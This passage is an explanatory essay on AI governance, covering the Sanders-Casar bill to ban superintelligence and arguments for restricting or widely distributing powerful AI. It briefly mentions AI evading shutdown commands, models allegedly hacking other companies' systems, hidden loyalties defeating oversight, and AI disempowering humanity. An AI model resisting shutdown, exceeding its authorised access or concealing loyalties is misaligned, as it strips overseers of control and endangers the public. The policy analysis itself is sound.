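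The first is a permanent ban. *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, from the Hong Kong news site HK01, reports that the bill would bar anyone from developing, deploying, owning or funding artificial superintelligence. The ban would also cover any system with warning signs that the bill treats as precursors of superintelligence. These include evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable versions of itself.

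The second part is a temporary pause on advanced AI. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version generally applies to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, and that the head of a new federal department would adjust the figure every year. HK01 gives the same threshold. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B fall below it but exceed the limit in Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty. S. 2938, an earlier Senate bill on AI risk, uses a higher threshold of 10^26, according to a summary on the website Congress Docket.

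During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not already public. Taken literally, these terms could stop a company from retraining a released model to fix a safety flaw. The pause would last until the new department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, so its length would depend partly on the president, who appoints the department's secretary. A president who disliked the law and refused to staff the department would therefore prolong the pause.

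The third part creates the Department of Artificial Intelligence, a cabinet department that would take advice from a board of experts and monitor frontier systems at every stage. Companies would need its approval before deploying an advanced model. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. Any plan for enforcing a ban has to specify who would control a body with such powers.

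The fourth part sets the penalties, which depend on a person's role. Company decision-makers, and individuals acting without a company, could face up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations. Sanders and Casar compare these prison terms with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Employees who did not make the decisions could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Companies could forfeit assets and face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as legal action that forces a company to dissolve permanently.

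Finally, the bill would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban through international agreements, coordination with allies and tools such as export controls. HK01 suggests this could mean restrictions on countries that kept developing such systems outside the agreed framework. The domestic ban would not depend on reaching any of these agreements.

### Would the ban cover today's models?

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their definition of superintelligence between announcing the bill and introducing it. Their one-page summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and any system that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. When they introduced the bill on 23 September, they described a system that exceeds human performance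 across most domains.

Both versions have a second test, based on what a system could do to people. In the summary, a system counts as superintelligence if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining" the American government. The later description covers destroying or disempowering humanity and overthrowing the federal government, but no longer mentions undermining it. This test could cover a system that was mediocre at most things but extremely good at hacking and persuasion. It fits a plot by a company better than one by a president, because a president would be using AI to keep control of the government he already heads.

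Removing the word "match" from the first test made a large difference. Under the summary of 3 September, almost any AGI would have been an illegal superintelligence, since AGI need only match people. On the day the sponsors published that summary, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI. Brockman has a commercial interest in saying so, but if he was right, the bill as first described would have banned the model.

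Even the narrower definition doesn't specify which humans a system must outperform. It is therefore unclear whether a model would qualify if it outperformed the average adult in eight fields out of ten and the best human specialist in two.

| Definition | Is the model a superintelligence? |
|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute: outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks | No, since it beats the best specialists in only two fields |
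| Sponsors' summary of 3 September: matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks | Yes, if "human" means the average adult |
| Bill at its introduction: exceeds human performance across most domains | Yes, if "human" means the average adult; no, if it means the best specialist |

Today's models already write software and answer expert-level questions in several sciences, so a court might find that some of them qualify as superintelligence if it compared them with an average adult. That would be much harder to conclude if the comparison were with the best specialist in each field. Developers who risk 20 years in prison would want to know which comparison applies before they start training.

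The test based on disempowering humanity has a different weakness. Nobody can safely confirm that a system is able to overthrow a government by letting it try, so a regulator would have to infer the ability from smaller signs, and the list of precursors helps with this. Nuclear treaties similarly control the material needed for a bomb, because inspectors can find and measure it before anyone has built a weapon.

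But the list of precursors may cover too much. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. The sponsors alleged that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta hacked into other companies' systems, and unauthorised cyberattacks are on the list. Tom's Guide counters that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might keep its model if it could remove the banned trait.

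That could be difficult, because much of the knowledge needed to break into a computer is also needed to protect one. The ban's effect also depends on whether a trait means that a model *can* carry out an attack, is inclined to, or once did so during a faulty test. A ban based on ability alone could cover many useful programming tools, while one that requires a pattern of bad behaviour might apply only after the harm its sponsors want to prevent.

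### Medicines and other lost benefits

A superintelligence that worked as its builders hoped might cure diseases and make people much richer, and a ban would postpone these benefits. Supporters of a ban answer that people can have most of them without the danger. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, who signed the 2025 statement, wants developers to build powerful tools that cure diseases without building autonomous, smarter-than-human machines. Scher and colleagues likewise designed their agreement to preserve access to safe, current AI applications.

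The strength of this answer depends on how much specialised tools can do. A program can predict how a molecule will behave without being able to plan a business or write a novel. But medical research also involves choosing questions, designing experiments and interpreting surprising results, and a system that did all of this well would be quite general. The Sanders-Casar pause would also apply to any advanced model above the compute threshold, including one intended only for medicine.

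Suppose, though, that no tool could substitute for superintelligence. About 62 million people die each year, out of a world population of roughly 8.2 billion. If we make the very generous assumption that a superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths from the day it arrived, each year of delay would result in 62 million deaths. Counting only people now alive, a 0.76% chance of human extinction has the same expected death toll. On this measure, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.76 percentage points.

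A thirty-year ban would have to reduce the risk by about 23 percentage points, so someone who put the total risk at 10% could not justify one this way. If a superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the required figure falls to about 2.3 points, and anyone who also counts future generations would accept a much smaller reduction. The calculation treats all deaths as equally bad and ignores everything except survival, but it shows how someone can favour a short ban and oppose a long one with the same estimate of the danger. The case for a ban also depends heavily on whether researchers would make progress on control during it. If they made none, the ban would delay the risk without reducing it, and people would die whom a superintelligence could have saved.

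### A rival that keeps going

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, shares many of the sponsors' worries but rejects their bill. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a federal AI agency, which he recommended to the Senate in 2023. He also thinks the country may need a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, until people understand regulation and alignment better. But he opposes a ban that is both permanent and unilateral. He wrote this on 3 September, before the bill's full text was public.

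His two complaints need different answers. Congress can repeal a permanent law, so in practice making the ban permanent determines who has to act when circumstances change. Under the 2025 statement, the government would review the ban once scientists and the public were satisfied. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, those who wanted to build a safe superintelligence would have to persuade both chambers and the president to change the law. Supporters may prefer this because it protects the ban from a pliable regulator. But an argument that begins "nobody *yet* knows" is harder to use in defense of a criminal law with no stated route to repeal.

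The complaint about acting alone is more serious. If American companies stopped and Chinese ones did not, the United States could lose its lead within months, and a government that American voters cannot influence might build a superintelligence anyway. The sponsors point to their international clause, especially export controls, which could deny other countries the chips they need. A supporter could add that the United States has a better chance of persuading others to stop once it has stopped itself. But a rival might still not stop, and export controls might make it more determined to produce its own chips. The case for a ban is therefore much stronger if several countries adopt it together. They would need ways to check compliance, and conflict could follow if one side suspected the other of cheating.

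Supporters who think superintelligence would escape anyone's control can also answer that the first country to build it would gain nothing. A government that understood this would want to stop too. But a rival government that thinks control is possible may treat an American ban as an opportunity.

Axios mentions critics who reject the premise. They see talk of an AI apocalypse as a kind of advertising for the industry, and think governments should deal with the harm AI does to people now. But advertising is a poor explanation for some of the bill's support. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) names current employees of AI companies who endorsed it, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said the most likely outcome of the present course was an "existential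 catastrophe for humanity". Because the law could close their employers down, their support is evidence that they are sincere, though they could still be wrong.

### The bill's prospects

President Trump opposes restrictions of this kind. The day before Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, he promised the United Nations General Assembly that "we will only encourage superintelligence". He may not have meant superintelligence in the technical sense, since Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that in the same speech he told his administration to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents, because "artificial" makes it sound fake. Executive Order 14409 includes some measures against national security risks, but it rejects what it calls overly burdensome regulation and rules out mandatory licences before companies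 release new models. The Sanders-Casar bill would require federal approval of this kind.

Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day. Republicans controlled both chambers, and the bills went to committee. On 3 November the Democrats won control of the House and the Senate. The following day Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who helped introduce the House bill, called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence to top the party's agenda from the first day of the new Congress. Tom's Guide reported on 6 November that the legislation was still in committee.

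Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of respondents said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. People can oppose a data centre because of noise or electricity bills, so these results do not show that they want to ban superintelligence. The law firm expects the new majorities to press for legislation on frontier AI safety, where some Republicans also support binding rules. However, it thinks divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

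The bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. If both chambers approved it, Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

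## The case for keeping powerful AI in few hands

The Sanders-Casar bill may never pass, and other countries may ignore it if it does. Some people who share its sponsors' fear of a catastrophe expect somebody to build very powerful AI regardless, and they want to limit who has it. They worry most about the harm a small group could do. If a model could guide an untrained person through making a pandemic virus, a single malicious user among a billion could cause a disaster. Publishing a model is also irreversible, whereas a government that has restricted one too tightly can relax the rules later. They think a few holders would be safer than many because somebody could inspect and punish a few, which would be impossible with many.

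### Bostrom's urn

The best-known version of the argument is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided drawing one through luck rather than wisdom.

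Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which nuclear weapons were easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group ever has. In Bostrom's version, anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard might have tried to keep this secret, but he would have had to tell other physicists why in order to persuade them to stop publishing. If the government had closed the physics departments, the dismissed students would have speculated about the reason, and some would have guessed it. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, governments might have responded to the destruction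 of several cities by confiscating glass and batteries, raiding homes, paying informants and executing offenders on the spot.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

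- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everybody condemns.
- The world has no dependable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a drop in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

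His two remedies address the first two features. Preventive policing would let a state stop a lone attacker before he acts. Global governance would restrain states themselves, which matters if a new weapon gives an advantage to whoever strikes first. Improving people's motives would be a poor substitute, because even a tiny remaining group who wanted to cause mass harm would be dangerous when one person can kill millions. If one person in ten million wanted to, a tool with 700 million users would have about 70 such users.

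Bostrom thinks that general protection against this kind of black ball would take real-time surveillance of the whole world, in some cases already in place before the dangerous invention appears. Narrower measures could help with particular dangers. For example, governments could allow only a few closely monitored companies to make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. A company that lets customers use an AI model over the internet, but keeps the weights to itself, works in much the same way.

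Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false. There may be no black ball, or a defence may arrive in time. The remedy is also dangerous, because constant surveillance might drive more people to violence, and the agency that ran it would have many of the powers a would-be dictator needs. Someone could therefore accept the hypothesis and still think the remedy is the greater danger.

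Advanced AI may speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies. A rifle gives its owner a fixed amount of power, but an AI that can do research might invent new weapons or build a better AI. Supporters of restriction doubt that other safeguards would be enough. Deterrence has worked among a few nuclear powers, but they argue it would not work among thousands of people, some of whom don't mind dying. Controls on materials work for uranium, but a future weapon may need nothing rare. Defenders would have to prepare for every weapon, because an attacker needs only one that works. Training a model of a given ability also gets cheaper every year, so a government that delayed restrictions would need more intrusive policing to enforce them later.

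### Chips, weights and safeguards

The nonproliferation plan of Hendrycks and colleagues is much milder than worldwide surveillance. It combines compute security, information security and AI security. Compute security would treat high-end chips like enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence that identified the buyer, and the buyer would report any resale or move. Inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records. New firmware, the code closest to the hardware, could let a chip estimate its location from signal delays and shut down if it was in the wrong country. Chips could also need a new cryptographic permit at regular intervals, so stolen ones would eventually stop working.

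Hendrycks and colleagues focus on chips because computing power strongly predicts an AI's ability. They cite a correlation of over 95% between training compute and scores on standard tests. But as algorithms improve, the controls would have to cover smaller and smaller stocks of hardware. The permits would also give whoever issued them a new power to switch off other people's AI.

Information security means protecting model weights and research ideas from theft. The thief could be a hacker, an employee who believes everyone should have the model, or a researcher whom foreign officials pressure during a visit home. Hendrycks and colleagues propose limiting access to staff who need it, letting companies vet applicants more thoroughly, and having intelligence agencies share what they know about hackers' methods.

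Hendrycks and colleagues want an international agreement not to publish the weights of any model with the skill of an expert virologist. They think publication may be much more dangerous than theft by a superpower, because terrorists are far more likely than states to make bioweapons. This is one reason they don't propose making companies secure against a rival superpower. Another is that securing them could take years, and companies would have to dismiss many of their best people, since Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies.

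AI security is meant to stop people from misusing models that a company hosts. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users send and receive, and interrupt the model when its internal activity suggests work on weapons. Some systems have withstood tens of thousands of attempts to bypass their safeguards before one succeeded. A virologist with a legitimate need could get fuller access after proving her identity.

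Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to test these safeguards but not to license AI companies, because they doubt that officials could keep up with best practice. Instead, the law would presume that a developer was partly responsible when somebody used its AI to cause great harm, which would give the developer a reason to keep improving its safeguards. Liability would work better for moderate harms than for the worst ones, because no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

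The plan would leave powerful AI with several companies and at least two superpowers. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose any state's attempt to gain a monopoly, partly because they expect rivals to sabotage the attempt. They also think nonproliferation would give governments time to stockpile protective equipment and make critical infrastructure harder to attack. But nonproliferation does little to stop those who have powerful AI from abusing it, so it matters a great deal who they are.

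### Companies, a government or an alliance

The mildest arrangement leaves frontier AI with private companies but requires them to get permission to train and release it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how a duty to notify the government of large training runs could grow into a licensing system. Before a run, the company would have to show that the run was acceptably safe, much as the builder of a nuclear power station must, and a regulator could refuse. Auditors would look for undeclared runs in large data centres, and the regulator would test the finished model before deciding whether to allow its release. A company that refused to take part would not get enough advanced chips to compete.

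Belfield would extend this system abroad with an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would check each country's rules, and countries that failed the check could not import advanced chips.

A national project would put one government in charge, and governments can impose stricter security than companies can. When Belfield wrote, no AI company could reliably keep out criminal gangs, let alone a hostile state. But keeping a project secret also hides it from the people who should oversee it. The United States paid for much of the Manhattan Project through an account that officials concealed from the cabinet, the vice president and Congress. Similar secrecy would help a president who wanted AI that obeyed only him.

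Belfield sees significant advantages in a partnership between the United States, allied democracies and the leading AI companies. He compares it to the programme that built the F-35 fighter, which the United States led while its allies shared the costs. It would begin with a pilot project. If that went well, the partnership could absorb the remaining private and national projects, perhaps by becoming for a time the only buyer of the best chips. He ranks the three arrangements from 1 (best) to 3 (worst):

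| | Private companies | National project | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Unlikely to provoke conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard for the holder to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If every property counts equally, companies and the national project tie with a total of 16, and the partnership does best with 10. But these scores are one researcher's judgements, and Belfield says specialists have reached no consensus. Feasibility should also get more than equal weight, because an arrangement can protect people only if it is actually set up.

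The partnership's good ratings on safety and misuse depend on the allies having real influence. Belfield expects the United States to consult them and then make the final decision itself. The machines would be on American soil, protected by American security agencies. Allies could still threaten to leave and withdraw their money and supplies, including the Dutch equipment and Taiwanese factories that chip production depends on. That threat would be strong while the project needed more chips, but much weaker once the project had built a system that gave the United States a decisive strategic advantage.

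### The monopoly that failed in 1946

The most centralised arrangement would give all dangerous work to one international body. The United States proposed this for nuclear energy when it was the only country with the bomb. In early 1946 a government committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal asked advisers led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer to draw up a plan. Under the plan, as Hatz (2025) describes it in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, nations would have surrendered the technology to an international organisation, which would have controlled the raw materials and had a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities.

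According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the Acheson-Lilienthal report relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment. The American government chose Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and he added swift penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto. In his speech of 14 June 1946, he told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005).

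The Soviet Union replied within days with a plan of its own. *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a LessWrong post from June 2026, describes the Soviet objection that Moscow would have had to accept intrusive inspections in exchange for a promise that the United States would eventually give up its bombs. This is a commitment problem, in which rivals don't believe a promise because its maker will later gain by breaking it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, which ended any chance of a central authority. The United Nations dissolved its atomic energy commission in 1952, and the IAEA, founded in 1957, had much weaker powers.

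A better draft would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call its failure "overdetermined", meaning that there were more than enough causes for it. The United States and the Soviet Union had conflicting interests around the world, and mistrust had been growing since early 1945. By the middle of 1946, about when Baruch gave his speech, the American government had given up any hope it had for international control. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn against reading too much into the outcome of a single case. They find it significant that influential Americans seriously considered giving up their country's nuclear monopoly.

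The plan's failure suggests that the leading country in AI could struggle to persuade its rivals that a monopoly is fair. Hatz reports one analysis in which the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. In that analysis, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else.

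AI may also be harder to control than the bomb was. As Zaidi and Dafoe point out, more nuclear weapons add little to a country's power once it can be sure of striking back, but nobody can see a similar limit for AI. Private companies build most AI, much of the science is public, and inspectors would find it harder to check than nuclear weapons. No AI disaster has yet shown everyone the danger, as Hiroshima did for the bomb. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), another version of the LessWrong post, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly. Nuclear history partly supports this, since only nine states have the bomb even though nobody ever created the planned central authority.

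### Would a sole holder be so bad?

Most supporters of restriction want to prevent any one person from controlling a superintelligence. A few think that this might be the least bad outcome available. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Developers will probably make the first superintelligence obey instructions, so the people who give the instructions will have far more power than everyone else.
2. Sharing it widely would not create a stable balance. Any holder might invent a new weapon or a stronger AI, and the first to attack might win, which would favour the most ruthless. Preventing this would require close surveillance of factories and data centres everywhere, and that would concentrate power again.
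3. Past rulers did most of their harm out of greed, fear or ignorance. King Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congo for its rubber, and many people starved under dictators whose officials told them what they wanted to hear. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would have no rivals to fear, no need for anyone's labour and an adviser able to tell him the truth.
4. Most people care about others at least a little. With almost unlimited wealth, even a rather selfish ruler could make everyone rich at hardly any cost to himself.
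5. People tend to become better when they are safe and hear honest criticism. Over decades or centuries, most rulers in this position would come to use their power well.

People who make this argument still consider concentration unsafe. They put the chance of a truly terrible ruler at roughly 1% to 10%. They would prefer a small cooperative group to a single person, and a pause to either, but they doubt a pause will happen. They also limit the argument to AI that could threaten humanity, and think sharing today's weaker open-weight models probably makes the world safer.

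The second premise has the most support, and many people who reject the rest accept it. The third supports arguments on both sides. A ruler who needs nobody's labour has no reason to exploit people, but he also has less reason to look after them. He could also order his truthful adviser to flatter him. The fifth premise has hardly any direct evidence, since no ruler has ever had such secure power.

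Critics compare a single dominant AI project to the One Ring in J.R.R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which wise characters refuse because they fear what its power would do to them. The critics argue that people behave well partly because others can reward and punish them. A company has to please its customers, and an elected politician has to listen to complaints. Someone who alone controlled superintelligence would not need to do either, and the people around them would soon learn to withhold bad news.

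He would also have little reason to give up his power, even if he thought the world would be better for it. He could always share it later, but once he had shared it he might not get it back. Even if he turned out to be kind, everyone else would live well only as long as he allowed it, like slaves with a generous master.

Defenders of a sole holder think that competition made past rulers cruel, while critics think that dependence on other people kept them from being worse. History can't settle this, because all past rulers had rivals and depended on others. With so much doubt, the argument from irreversibility also works against a sole holder, because removing a bad ruler who had a superintelligence would be as impossible as recalling published weights.

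### Few systems under wider control

If many people could share control of a few AI systems, the world might avoid both the spread of dangerous models and an all-powerful owner. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a citizens' assembly could vote on the values an AI should have, and that developers could train the AI to follow them. Legislators could vote on what a government's AI should work on. Belfield describes chips that would start a large training run only after every party to an agreement had approved it cryptographically, which would give each party a veto.

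A central project could also train the best models and let many companies adapt and sell them. There could also be three or four projects instead of one. They would have to compete for customers, and if one behaved badly the others could punish it, unless they colluded.

All of these schemes depend on whoever operates the machines. An assembly's votes matter only if engineers train the model to follow them, and a hidden loyalty in the model could defeat those votes. A veto over training does not stop someone from misusing a finished model, so the parties would need similar control over running it. But if each party could veto that too, any one of them could block an urgent response to an attack. A central project could also cut off the companies that relied on its models.

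The best time to demand a share of control is before the system exists, because its builders still need other people's money, chips and staff, and may not need them afterwards. Yet Belfield doubts that even America's closest allies could get a formal say in a project's decisions, although they supply much of what it would need. The chips that could enforce a veto were still in development when he wrote, and they would have to withstand tampering by a government that had them on its own territory.

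## The case for distributing powerful AI widely

Even when many people share control of an AI system, whoever operates it may be able to ignore the others. Supporters of wide distribution therefore want many powerful systems run by different groups. They think power is safest when those who hold it have rivals, as parties do in elections and firms do in markets. They disagree about what to distribute. Some want developers to publish their models' weights, some care more about cheap access, and others work mostly on defences that anyone can use.

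### OpenAI's founding aim

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory whose founders wanted to keep any one party from controlling advanced AI. In *Introducing OpenAI*, OpenAI (2015) called AI "an extension of individual human wills" and wanted it "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The original wording seems to have been the more cautious "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted that phrase from the website a day later, and Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced a press release containing it.

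OpenAI's founders were blunter in their emails. Elon Musk, a co-founder who gave OpenAI $38 million, feared that Google's DeepMind would build AGI first. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes him in 2016 on DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". A year later, when Musk was negotiating for control of a planned for-profit version of OpenAI, his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever made the same argument against him. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", so it made no sense to build a structure in which he could become the dictator. Musk had proposed to start with control and then dilute it to about a quarter of the votes on a large board. OpenAI (2024) published these emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* while he was suing the company, so the selection probably favours its side.

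The founders did not promise to publish everything. In November 2015 Sam Altman suggested that OpenAI's board should have to approve any technology that might endanger humanity before its release. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) quotes an email in which Sutskever explained that "Open" meant everyone should benefit from AI, but that "it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup". According to VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk*, Sutskever added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term because it helped with recruitment.

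OpenAI then moved further from its original form because it needed money. In early 2017 its leaders concluded that AGI would take billions of dollars a year, far more than they expected to raise as a charity, and in 2019 they set up a company that could take investment. Musk later sued, accusing them of stealing a charity. Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026) reports that he lost because he had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. By then investors valued the company at $852 billion. Largely because frontier AI was so expensive, people who sincerely feared concentrated power had built one of the few organisations able to create it.

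### Zuckerberg's balance of power

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made the most prominent recent case for distribution in the company's letter *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026. He expects people to be using superintelligence within a few years. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks others discuss.

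Zuckerberg argues that because people want different things, a single superintelligence would have to favour some people's values over others'. It could not be benevolent to everyone, and no amount of technical work would remove the conflict. He would rather give each person an agent that pursues that person's goals. People and businesses with competing aims would then check one another, and together check governments and large companies. He also expects this approach to produce more invention, since many great advances came from outsiders, such as the Wright brothers in their bicycle shop.

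He illustrates the argument with a lawyer. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose. If everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today, when one side often has far more skill and money than the other. He makes the same comparison for business, where a single firm with superintelligence would crush its competitors, and for computer security, where a lone attacker could break into almost anything but universal access would let everyone repair their systems. (Whether defenders would really keep up is a separate question.)

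The courtroom comparison depends on two conditions that may not hold elsewhere. First, a court has a judge, who applies the same rules to both sides and can call on the police to enforce the result. Rival companies sometimes have such a referee, but rival armies do not. Second, the two lawyers must be about equally good. PPC Land, a trade publication for advertisers, points out that Zuckerberg compares one person having superintelligence with everyone having it, and leaves out the case where everyone has some but a few have much more. His own plan would produce that case, because Meta would offer a free version to billions of people and auction extra computing power. A corporation could buy its lawyer 10,000 hours of thought while its opponent had only the free version.

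Zuckerberg's harshest criticism is of the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe. He writes that history gives no reason to expect good results from a supposedly enlightened absolute ruler. He thinks the most dangerous scenario is one where leading labs keep the powerful models they train for themselves, because no other system could then check those models. This is a good reply to anyone who would trust a single holder of powerful AI. It is a weaker reply to most supporters of restriction, who also reject a monopoly, and it does not address those who want nobody to have superintelligence.

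The letter also addresses the fear that people will lose their bargaining power when AI does their work. Zuckerberg argues that computing power will always be limited and that inventing new things will often be a more valuable use for it than automating old jobs. If people's abilities grow faster than automation, employment may even rise. PPC Land offers a counterexample from Meta, whose automated advertising tools do work that media buyers used to do and have reached an annual revenue rate of more than $75 billion. This shows that automation can be very profitable, though one product does not refute a forecast about the whole economy.

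### What Meta would still hold back

Zuckerberg also limits what Meta will publish, writing that it will resume releasing "some" open models. On the day of the letter, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal computer, and Axios reported that a version of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 would follow within weeks.

Several of his other commitments limit who gets what, and when:

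- **Release criteria.** Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. Zuckerberg writes that neither he nor anyone else should be the sole decision-maker. But he also controls Meta's voting shares, and therefore who sits on the board.
- **Checkpoints for the government.** A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training. Zuckerberg wants leading labs to give the government these copies, along with technical staff, so that officials can repair critical systems before the public gets the finished model. He accepts that the government might have better models than citizens for a while.
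- **Chip export controls.** He wants the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips, because this has slowed foreign labs. Foreigners could use and modify American models, but they would find it harder to build their own.

Zuckerberg presents giving the government early access to checkpoints as a way to avoid delay. If officials see a model early, they have less reason to hold up its release, and he thinks the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed by even a month. The arrangement might work well against criminals, but it does much less to protect citizens from their own government, even though Zuckerberg wants the balance of power to favour individuals. The government would always have the newest model first, and a president could use one of those checkpoints to build AI that obeyed only him.

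Zuckerberg's support for export controls puts him closer to Hendrycks and colleagues than his rhetoric suggests, since they also want to keep advanced chips from some actors. He differs from them on software, where he opposes restrictions on foreign open models and defends distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers, which lets weaker developers catch up with stronger ones.

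### Buterin: protection without a protector

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, distrusts central control as much as Zuckerberg does but thinks distribution alone would be dangerous. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls his alternative "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". "Differential" means speeding up some technologies more than others, and he would favour those that are more useful for protecting than for destroying.

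Buterin's reason is political as well as technical. He argues that small communities can stay free without a strong ruler when defence is easy, as in democratic Switzerland. If attack is easy, people face a constant risk of catastrophe, or someone offers to protect them and stays in charge permanently. He therefore criticises people who want to spread AI but pay little attention to defence, because in a world that favours attackers, their approach might prevent the dictatorship they fear but lead to a different one.

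He also objects to safety plans that rely on a trusted central authority, because that authority can be the source of the danger or can be wrong. The World Health Organization, for instance, took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes him criticising plans that give a small group "extreme and opaque power" in the hope that they use it wisely.

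Buterin describes how his approach might handle a new virus in 2042. Wastewater monitoring has stopped two earlier outbreaks, but this one reaches the city. Most buildings filter their air. People download an update that lets their pocket air testers detect the virus, and laboratories anywhere can follow published instructions to make a vaccine. About 60% of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. Because the filters have already slowed transmission, this is enough for each case to cause less than one new case on average, and the outbreak dies away in two months without anyone ordering a lockdown. The story is fictional and assumes that several technologies work and are cheap, but it shows how people could protect themselves without first agreeing on a central authority.

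The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety researchers, who said that if superintelligence is only a few years away, there is no time to build all these defences, so somebody also has to slow the dangerous technology down. His preferred response is legal liability, mainly for those who use AI but also for those who deploy or develop it. He would also consider making people liable if an AI hijacks their equipment to do catastrophic harm, which would give owners of servers and laboratories a reason to secure them.

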